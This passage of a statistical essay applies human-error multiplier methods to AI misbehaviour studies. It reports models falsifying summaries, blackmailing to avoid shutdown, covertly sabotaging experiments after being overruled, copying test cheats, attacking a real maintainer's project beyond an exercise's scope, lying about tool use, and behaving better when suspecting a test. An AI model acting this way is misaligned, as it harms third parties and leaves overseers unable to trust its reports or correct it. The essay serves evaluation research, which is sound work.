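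This is why human reliability analysts define error probability per opportunity. If an AI developer took the odds ratio of 17 for GPT-4o as the effect of pressure and applied it to a single request under a tight deadline, they would be counting up to 13 opportunities as one.

### A harmless name for the same tool

The researchers also ran the tasks with a less alarming name for the forbidden tool. In one scenario, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" became "enable_direct_log_access_mode". The tool's function, the instruction not to use it and the warning about the consequences stayed the same. Under full pressure, o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, an odds ratio of about 8, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose only from 77.8% to 78.6%.

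For o4-mini, the name of a tool mattered more than 12 rounds of pressure, though a list of performance shaping factors for AI would probably not include tool names. An analyst of human error might put them under ergonomics, with badly labelled controls. However, a bad label misleads an operator about what a control does, whereas these models had an accurate description of the tool.

The published figures also make it possible to check whether pressure and naming interact. The share of failures that came before the first message gives an approximate failure rate for the harmless name without pressure. The table compares the effect of renaming at the two extremes of pressure.

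| Model | Odds ratio for renaming, no pressure | Odds ratio for renaming, full pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| o4-mini | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| o3 | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 1.9 |

For Claude Sonnet 4, a single odds ratio of about 7 would describe the effect of renaming both with and without pressure. No single ratio would do so for GPT-4o, because renaming had much less effect under pressure. Multiplying odds can therefore work well for one model and badly for another, even with the same two factors and the same scenarios.

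### A browser's instructions and a missing tool

*PropensityBench* leaves the model no permitted way to finish its task. In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues built four more realistic settings in which the agent could do its job honestly but also had a chance to protect itself, gain resources or preserve its goals. They usually ran each condition 100 times and counted how often the agent covertly took the misaligned action.

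The agents almost never misbehaved, even with every incentive at its strongest. The one exception was Gemini 3 Pro in a budgeting task where the agent finds that the cheapest option is to delete the agent itself. In 3 of 100 runs, the model falsified the figures in its summary for the user.

*Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code. Gemini models did not scheme unless the prompt encouraged agency or gave them a hidden goal, and even then only sometimes. The two studies share an author, David Lindner, so they are not fully independent.

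Hopman and colleagues then added short passages to the agent's instructions that encouraged it to act independently and pursue its goals. Passages that testers had written to provoke misbehaviour raised Gemini 3 Pro's misbehaviour rate in the budgeting task from 3% to 91%, an odds ratio of over 300. With such passages, Grok 4 misbehaved in all four settings, but in only 3 to 20% of runs.

Passages with a similar message from real products, such as the coding tools Cursor and Codex, mostly left the rates near zero, but one from the web browser Comet raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 59%. The model cited the passage's wording to justify deceiving the user. A developer who classified prompts only by whether they encourage agency would put the Comet passage in the same category as the harmless ones, and no single multiplier would fit them all.

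Since most rates were too low to study, the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro with the Comet passage to test other changes.

| Condition | Rate |
|---|---|
| Original version | 59% |
| The agent faces replacement, not deletion | 3% |
| The agent's analysis is one input among many | 7% |
| All three incentives (stakes, influence, oversight) low | 1% |
| Without the tool for editing files | 7% |
| Without any tools | 63% |

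In Hopman and colleagues' experiment, removing the threat of deletion divided the odds of misbehaviour by about 47, and reducing the agent's influence over the outcome divided them by 19. Järviniemi and colleagues found that whether misbehaving would achieve anything had only a small and inconsistent effect. Part of this difference may come from circular analysis, since Hopman and colleagues started from a combination of conditions they already knew produced a high rate. Järviniemi and colleagues instead averaged over 23 models, many of which hardly reacted to anything.

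The effect of tools is harder to fit into a formula. Removing the editing tool cut the rate from 59% to 7%, but removing all the tools left it at 63%. If each tool had its own odds ratio, the editing tool's would be 19, and removing all the others would have to raise the odds 23-fold. The direction of the effect also depended on the model, with Gemini 3 Pro generally scheming more when it had tools and Grok 4 scheming less. A developer who adds or removes one tool between testing an agent and releasing it can't assume that the old rate still roughly holds.

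Telling the agent that the user would read the spreadsheet later raised the rate of tampering by up to 25% in some combinations, although such oversight should have discouraged it. The researchers concluded from the model's written reasoning that the remark had drawn its attention to the chance to edit the spreadsheet before the user read it. They take this as a sign that associations in the prompt drive the behaviour more than calculation about getting caught does.

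For a multiplier scheme, getting the direction of an effect wrong is more serious than getting its size wrong. If an analyst gives oversight a multiplier of 0.5 when the true one is 0.2, the estimate is too cautious. If the true multiplier is 1.5, the analyst will report that oversight has made the agent safer when it has made the agent more dangerous.

The study had only 100 runs per condition, too few to show how the large effects combine. If removing the deletion threat and reducing the agent's influence affected the odds independently, doing both would lower the rate to about 0.16%. The observed rate with all three incentives low was 1%, but one case in 100 runs is compatible with true rates from about 0.03% to 5%.

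### Starting from zero

Every nominal error probability in the HEART and SPAR-H tables is above zero. AI developers, however, often have to start from an observed misbehaviour rate of zero. Multiplying that rate by any factor still gives zero, so they need to know how high the true rate could be.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* runs in a row without misbehaviour is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

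(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 95% confidence, 100 clean runs therefore rule out rates above about 3%, and 50 rule out rates above about 6%.

A developer can multiply this bound, but the result may be useless. Gemini 3 Pro misbehaved in 3% of runs of the budgeting task, and the Comet passage raised this to 59%. Another model with no cases in 100 runs could also have a true rate of 3%. If the passage had the same effect on that model, the model would misbehave in 59% of runs, so its clean record is weak evidence of how it would behave with a different prompt.

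The bound is more useful when the developer divides it by the odds ratio. Suppose that a model behaves well in all 100 runs of a scenario with a deletion threat, and that the threat multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 47. The bound without the threat is then about 0.07%, which would take about 4,500 clean runs to establish directly. Good behaviour in a provocative test can therefore be strong evidence about ordinary use, provided that the odds ratio applies to this model, which the developer can't confirm from that test.

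Statisticians sometimes avoid zeros by adding half a case. No cases in 100 runs then becomes 0.5/101, or about 0.5%, and no cases in 1,000 runs becomes about 0.05%. This makes the calculation possible, but the result mostly reflects the number of runs.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines how strongly a clean result supports a lower harm rate. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, so it is good evidence for that rate. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, so it is very weak evidence.

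Kaur's calculation also requires roughly independent trials. Running one budgeting task a hundred times gives a hundred trials of that task, but closer to one trial of whether the model would falsify a summary somewhere in a company's work.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used 17 experiments to study the influence of other agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to write code just to satisfy a test, and had to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test.

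Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of runs when working alone. In teams, the agents shared a record of each other's programs and whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected them. When the record showed only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when it showed a teammate's accepted cheat.

Across ten comparisons, an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by an average of 119 (95% confidence interval 72 to 197). The interval is for that average, not for the effect on any one model. In one experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three models.

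| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats | Odds ratio for the first cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 7 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | 31 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | 62 |

All three odds ratios are below the interval for the average. The first cheating teammate also had the largest effect. For gpt-4.1, the first multiplied the odds by 62 and the next two together by only 2.6, so an analyst could not use the same multiplier for each cheating teammate.

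Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs, which is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5%. Vaid's secondary analysis, which gave an average odds ratio of 63, excluded comparisons with no cheating in either condition. This exclusion is standard, but it means the odds ratio describes only models that cheat at least sometimes.

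Small details changed the results for gpt-5.6-luna too. With no cheat in view, adding one sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. In 48 of 84 runs, agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but they copied one that the experimenters had written in only 11 of 84. An analyst would naturally rate both as "accepted cheat in the record", although the odds of copying differed by a factor of nine.

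A cheat in the record also shows the agent how to cheat, so part of its effect may be on ability rather than propensity. The labels help separate the two because Vaid could change them without changing the code. The odds of copying were 22 times higher when the record marked the cheat as accepted than when it marked the cheat as rejected, withdrew the acceptance after an audit, or gave no label. But rejection was a weak safeguard. When an AI reviewer read the submissions, it rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the record still cheated.

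Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating less when the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record. A message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule multiplied the odds of cheating by 0.04 when the cheat was unlabelled and by 0.14 when it was labelled as accepted. After the warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82% copied an accepted one. A developer who measured the warning's effect before any cheat had been accepted would greatly overestimate its effect afterwards.

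Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far a single cheat could spread. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

In THERP's terms this is dependence. For a nominal probability of 2%, THERP's formulas give 16% for moderate dependence and 51% for high dependence, so the networks fall between the two. The 94% for accepted cheats is between high and complete dependence, and the result for Claude Opus 5.5 shows no dependence. An analyst who judged the level of dependence by whether the agents share a record would have put all of these cases in the same class.

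The comparison of 44% with 2% is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records, because after the first round chance alone no longer decided which agents had cheating neighbours. For example, an agent in a network with many warnings was less likely to have a cheating neighbour and, for other reasons, less likely to cheat itself. The effect also depended on the task. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents (counting each once per round) cheated, although every network had a planted cheater.

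### Comparing the effects

The table shows how much the same change differed between models, as odds ratios.

| Change | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| From no pressure to full pressure | 2.2 (o4-mini) | 91 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Harmless name for the tool, under full pressure | 1.05 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 7.8 (o4-mini) |
| First accepted cheat in the record | 7 (gpt-5.6-terra) | 62 (gpt-4.1) |

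o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash swap places between the first two rows, so a developer could not fix the problem by giving each model a general "sensitivity" and scaling every factor by it. o4-mini hardly reacted to pressure but relied heavily on the tool's name. Gemini 2.0 Flash, under pressure, used the tool whatever it was called.

The directions of these three effects are more reliable than their sizes. Pressure raised the misbehaviour rate in every model tested, and an accepted cheat raised it in every model except Claude Opus 5.5. The effects of oversight and tools varied even in direction. An analyst could reasonably list pressure and the example of peers as factors that make misbehaviour more likely, but would have to test oversight and tools in each new setup.

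Results for a company's earlier models are also an unreliable guide to the effects on its later ones. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues gave models sample programs from a teammate that had learned to cheat in training. When given ten samples of a cheat that reports failed tests as passed, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, the OpenAI models copied and the Anthropic model did not.

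The form of the cheat mattered just as much. When the samples instead stopped the tests before any failure could register, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in only 19% of its submissions. Hu and colleagues suggest that a cheat in a separate file looks like part of an ordinary test setup, while a bare command to stop looks unrelated to the task. More samples did not always increase copying. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 28% to 15% when it was shown ten samples of this second cheat rather than five.

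There is some evidence that models have stable overall tendencies. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, scored 24 models on 904 scenarios and found that models that did well on one kind of behaviour, such as honesty, tended to do well on most others. That supports ranking models by their general conduct. But a developer adjusting a misbehaviour rate also needs to know how much a particular model's behaviour changes when someone adds a deadline or removes a tool, which an overall score does not measure.

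## Whether the model thinks it is being tested

A multiplier only adjusts the starting rate a tester supplies. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, that rate is too low for ordinary use, and multipliers for threats, goals and tools will not correct it. Evaluation awareness is also harder to study than those factors, because testers can add a deadline to half the runs but usually have to infer what a model suspects from what it writes.

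The difficulty appears in both a 2025 blackmail scenario and a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which a model attacked a real software project.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a model with access to a fictional company's email reads that the company is about to shut it down and that the person responsible is having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), the set-up leaves the model only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

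The scenario contains more than one provocation. According to The Jerusalem Post, misconduct was most likely if the model was facing replacement or had conflicting goals. That suggests either could trigger misconduct, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. The twelve-factor study is a better guide, because its researchers adapted some of Anthropic's scenarios and varied the two separately. They found that goal conflict multiplied the odds by only about 1.5 and that threats had a less consistent effect, so most of the 96% probably comes from the scenario baseline.

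Anthropic's researchers also found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often in runs where it wrote that the situation was real than in runs where it wrote that it was in a test. The obvious explanation is that suspecting a test makes the model less likely to blackmail. If so, a rate averaged over both kinds of run is too low for real use.

All these models are now old, and Anthropic's models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have scored zero on the blackmail test. The press has also covered the scenario widely, so newer models may recognise it.

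Newer models still fail in other scenarios. In one that Lynch and colleagues tested in 2026, the model works on an experiment at an AI company after the project lead has overruled its objection to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference once, and the other ten models never did in their 200 runs. Several of those ten interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs.

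Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the model that most often voiced suspicion of a test, in 12 of its 20 runs. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The odds ratio is 1.4, but with so few runs the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 8.5. Suspicion might improve this model's behaviour, as it seemed to with Claude Opus 4, worsen it, or have no effect.

### Why a stated belief is weak evidence

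More runs would narrow that range but would not solve the main problem. The experimenters did not control whether the model believed it was being tested, so something else about a run may affect both what the model says about its situation and what it does.

Suppose a model reasons carefully in half of its runs and hastily in the other half. Careful reasoning makes it more likely to notice that the story is contrived and less likely to blackmail anyone. Suppose also that believing it is being tested has no effect on its behaviour.

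| Per 100 runs | Says it is a test | Says it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Careful runs (10% blackmail) | 40 | 10 |
| Hasty runs (70% blackmail) | 10 | 40 |
| Cases of blackmail | 11 | 29 |
| Blackmail rate | 22% | 58% |

The true effect of evaluation awareness in this example is zero, but a tester who compared the two columns would find an odds ratio of about 5 and might enter that in a table of factors as the effect.

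The belief can also be a result of the decision. A model that is going to decline, or to finish its task no matter what, may call the situation a test to justify that choice. Some suspicion never appears in the text, so a model that doesn't mention a test may still suspect one. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for deception, distinguishes "verbalized" from "unverbalized" awareness and argues that outside testers need access to a model's internals to deal with both.

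Changing a model's awareness of being tested and observing the effect gives much stronger evidence than comparing what models said, though the intervention may alter other beliefs too. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that injecting it reduced such behaviour. Differences in how carefully the model happened to reason can't explain this, because the researchers made the change.

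### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave models a standard kind of cybersecurity exercise, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%), with effects on real people and organisations. This result is compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 35%.

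In the worst of these runs, Mythos 5 attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as a simulated person whom the exercise's designers had put there.

This differs from the blackmail case, where calling the situation a test went with better behaviour. Mythos 5 had correct information that it was in an exercise, but it wrongly treated a real person as part of the exercise and used this to justify the attack. The institute's researchers therefore distinguish *simulation awareness*, the belief that the surroundings are not real, from "evaluation awareness", which they use more narrowly than usual to mean the suspicion that testers are checking the model's conduct. The first may make a model more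 willing to do harm, and the second may make it less willing. A single multiplier for "thinks it is a test" would mix two effects that can work in opposite directions.

### Telling the model that the target is real

Would Mythos 5 have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real? Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to find out by replaying the incident. (Olli Järviniemi also led the twelve-factor study.)

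On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers stopped the original run just before a key step in the attack and took the summary from that point. Where the summary described real people as simulated, they substituted neutral wording. They then inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. The model resumed the task from the edited summary, while another language model invented the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the real internet. For each model, the researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16.

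The additions did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. With all 16 in place it continued the attack in every replay, which is compatible with a true rate no lower than about 89%. (The count includes runs in which the model only prepared for further harmful action.)

In separate runs, the researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly about the same situation. After about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The size of the gap between models' answers and their actions depends on how the question is worded. When the models were asked more plainly whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

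When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 replays (12%), far fewer than with the facts alone. At face value, this instruction divided the odds of continuing by more than 50. That is still a high rate for ignoring an explicit prohibition, although developers would normally put such a rule in the model's main instructions rather than in a summary of its own work.

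This is stronger evidence than the comparison of Claude Opus 4's statements, because the researchers set how much information each replay contained and chose the additions at random. Careful and hasty runs should therefore be equally common at every level of information.

However, the experimenters assigned only the information the model received, and the model may not have believed it. The attack rate may have stayed flat because Mythos 5 went on treating the maintainer as simulated whatever the summary said, or because it accepted that the maintainer was real and attacked anyway. The experiment measures the effect of telling the model the truth, which a developer can do, but not the effect of the model believing it.

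Some of the evidence favours the first explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all of them concluded that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that an AI ran the project, though many human programmers use such assistants. Other arguments were circular, such as one that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it. When the researchers repeated the question after every turn, Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, though the evidence did not support this.

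They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task. If they are right, the belief is partly a product of the attack, and comparing runs by stated belief would reverse cause and effect. But in many of the runs with attacks, the models never mentioned real-world harm in their reasoning, so a false belief can't be the whole explanation.

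The gap between answers and actions also rules out correcting a test rate by asking the model how it would behave outside the test. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with their measured behaviour on nine sets of tests. When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions were almost uncorrelated with their behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.04. Showing them the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about AI agents in general gave 0.28. Models also underestimated their own misbehaviour, by an average of 42 percentage points on *PropensityBench*.

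### Newer models attack less and suspect more

To see whether the incident was an isolated case, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with an opportunity to attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model attempted the last stage of an attack, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Attempted the last stage | Main reason for not doing so |
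|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
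| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero may reflect a lack of ability more than a low propensity, since the model mostly stopped because it expected or met obstacles. It could attack more often where attacking is easier. Claude Opus 4.8's zero may be an underestimate, since most of its runs hit a length limit before they were due to end.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but their reasoning also mentioned far more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5's reasoning did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot be confident that the improvement comes from better alignment rather than greater awareness of being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on which explains the improvement.

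The figures put some limits on the second explanation. No attacks in 300 runs implies a true rate below about 1%. If Claude Opus 5.5 would still attack in 60% of runs in which it suspected nothing, and never in the others, it would have to suspect a test in more than 98% of runs. That is a large share, but unvoiced suspicion could account for some of it. Awareness also doesn't have to explain the whole improvement to make the measured rate misleading.

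Awareness of being tested has since become very common. In a government test that UK AISI reported in December 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model with that much suspicion completed 300 runs without misbehaving, only about 12 of those runs would contain no voiced suspicion, and 12 runs without misbehaviour are compatible with a misbehaviour rate as high as 22%.

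OpenAI's models show the opposite trend in attacks. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a higher attack rate for GPT-6 Astra (32%) than for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. In 89% of runs, Astra correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. If it attacked because it thought nothing was at stake, 32% could be too high an estimate for real use.

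But a tester can't dismiss the rate on those grounds, because Mythos 5 expressed the same kind of belief about a real person. In separate incidents that Anthropic disclosed, testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

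### How suspicion distorts a multiplier

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. A scenario's misbehaviour rate can then change just because the model suspects a test more or less often.

| Share of runs in which the model suspects a test | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 19.6% |
| 50% | 10.5% |
| 96% | 1.8% |

Training a model to recognise tests better, and changing nothing else, would lower its misbehaviour rate in tests from 19.6% to 1.8%. Its rate in ordinary use would stay near 20% if it rarely suspected a test there.

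Suspicion can also hide the effect of another factor. Suppose that without a threat this kind of model misbehaves in 10% of its unsuspecting runs, and that a threat multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the rate to 31%. In suspecting runs the rate is 1% with or without a threat. But the threat also makes the story look contrived, so the share of suspecting runs rises from 10% to 70%. The overall rate of misbehaviour therefore rises only from 9.1% to 9.9%. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the threat itself causes the suspicion. The experiment correctly measures the effect of a threat in a test, where threats arouse suspicion, but a developer who applied the result to ordinary use would wrongly conclude that threats hardly matter. Voiced suspicion was common in parts of the twelve-factor study, so it may explain some of the small effects found there.

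### Operators who know they are in a simulator

Reactor operators in a simulator also know that they are being watched, and analysts of human error use the results anyway. This works better for people than for AI models partly because the operators' awareness is constant. All 14 Halden crews knew throughout that they were in a simulator. That may have shifted their failure rates, but it can't explain why every crew with the misleading valve indicator failed and every crew with the correct one succeeded. An AI model's suspicion that it is being tested varies between runs and can change with the factor being studied.

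Simulator data should be a much better guide to real-world rates of slips than of deliberate rule-breaking. An operator who misreads a gauge was already trying to read it correctly, so knowing that an instructor is watching helps only a little. But an operator who habitually skips a tedious check can do it when the instructor is there. The AI behaviour that most worries developers is closer to deliberate rule-breaking, and a model that suspects it is being tested can change its choice completely.

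For each scenario, testers can at least report how often the model said it suspected a test, along with how often it misbehaved. They can also repeat some runs with the model's awareness of being tested artificially reduced, or make the tests more realistic, as OpenAI has tried to do by replaying conversations from real use.

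## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates from replayed conversations

A developer who adjusts a test rate with multipliers needs a baseline, a list of the differences between the test and ordinary use, and a multiplier for each difference. Direct sampling needs none of these. The developer takes situations from ordinary use, puts the new model in them and counts how often it misbehaves. Each context appears in the sample about as often as it does in ordinary use, so the share of bad replies estimates the unconditional rate.

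Marcus Williams (not the Williams who invented HEART) and colleagues at OpenAI call their version of this *deployment simulation*. They tested it on successive releases in the GPT-5 series.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI wants a forecast for GPT-5.4 while ChatGPT's users are still talking to GPT-5.2.

1. Software removes account identifiers and identifying details from recent conversations. The researchers then pick user messages at random and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message.
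2. They discard GPT-5.2's reply to that message and have GPT-5.4 write a new one.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another model grades each reply against a fixed description of each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare the two rates.

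For example, a user might have spent six messages planning a trip and then asked for the price of a train ticket. GPT-5.4 receives the whole exchange and answers the last question. If it invents a price and says it came from a web search, the grader should flag the reply as lying about tools.

The forecast is a rate per reply, much as analysts of human error calculate error rates per opportunity. The same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, so a grader that misses half of all lies will miss them in both. Close agreement therefore shows that the forecast correctly predicted the rate at which the grader would flag replies, which may differ from the true rate of misbehaviour.

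Real conversations also contain few signs that the model is being tested. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real or as tests, it labelled as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations.

### Twenty kinds of misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concern honesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so the rates describe ordinary ChatGPT use.

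The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. As in the Halden study, nobody could fit the predictions to the results, but the main figures are not strictly pre-release forecasts. The researchers also corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes, and both corrections made their method look worse relative to rival methods.

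### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. According to the summary, the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

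| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the forecast was only 4% too low. The rate of calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search, also tripled, but the forecast was for a large fall and was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

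A median error of a factor of 1.5 is excellent by the standards of human reliability analysis, where analysts often accept a factor of ten. But the task was easier, because each model resembled the one before it. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 would have given about the same median error, and the researchers found no evidence in their registered test that simulation was more accurate overall.

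They point out that simulation did better where it mattered most, in categories whose actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was in 8 of 11 such cases, compared with 3 of 9 where the rate changed less. But dividing the results this way favours simulation, because the old rate must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second. Nobody knows before the release which group a category will fall into.

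The better evidence is on the direction of change, which the old rate does not forecast. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of the cases where a rate changed by at least 1.5. Within the nine categories of harmful content that OpenAI's older tests also cover, it was right in 12 of 13 such cases. For smaller changes in those nine categories, it was right in only 8 of 14 cases, which is close to chance.

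### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently or because the simulation does not reproduce the system they use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write new replies in conversations its users had already had with it. Any difference between the new replies and the original ones must come from the simulation or from chance, since the model and the conversations are the same.

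Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. The researchers estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from what serves ChatGPT's users, and they have since fixed this. An analyst listing factors that might affect an AI's honesty would probably not have thought of the serving software.

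Conversations from GPT-5.2's users, by contrast, were a good substitute for conversations from GPT-5.4's users. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply a rate from one period to the next, although in a typical category, a single model's rate varied more from week to week than it changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI changing the model's standing instructions between releases. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

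### Difficult prompts as scenario rates

OpenAI's older tests use "challenging prompts", real conversations chosen because earlier models misbehaved in them. Real users wrote the prompts, so they are less contrived than the blackmail scenario. But because OpenAI selected for misbehaviour, the failure rates on them are the closest figures here to unadjusted scenario rates. The table compares these rates with GPT-5.4's rates in use.

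| Category | Difficult prompts | Actual use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | 1,200 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.004% | 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | 61 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.005% | none |

A developer who wanted to convert these test rates with one number would have to choose a ratio between 61 and 1,200. Using odds instead of probabilities would change each ratio by at most 27%. The ratio can also differ between models. For hate, it was about 1,000 for GPT-5 and 120 for GPT-5.2. For harassment, it varied less, at about 340 for GPT-5.2 and 330 for GPT-5.4. In its safety report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI gives a failure rate of about 18% on difficult harassment prompts and a forecast of 0.056% in use, a ratio of about 320.

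Williams and colleagues also tried a more careful conversion. For each category, they fitted a line to the results of the three earlier models:

log(rate in use) = *a* × log(rate on difficult prompts) + *b*.

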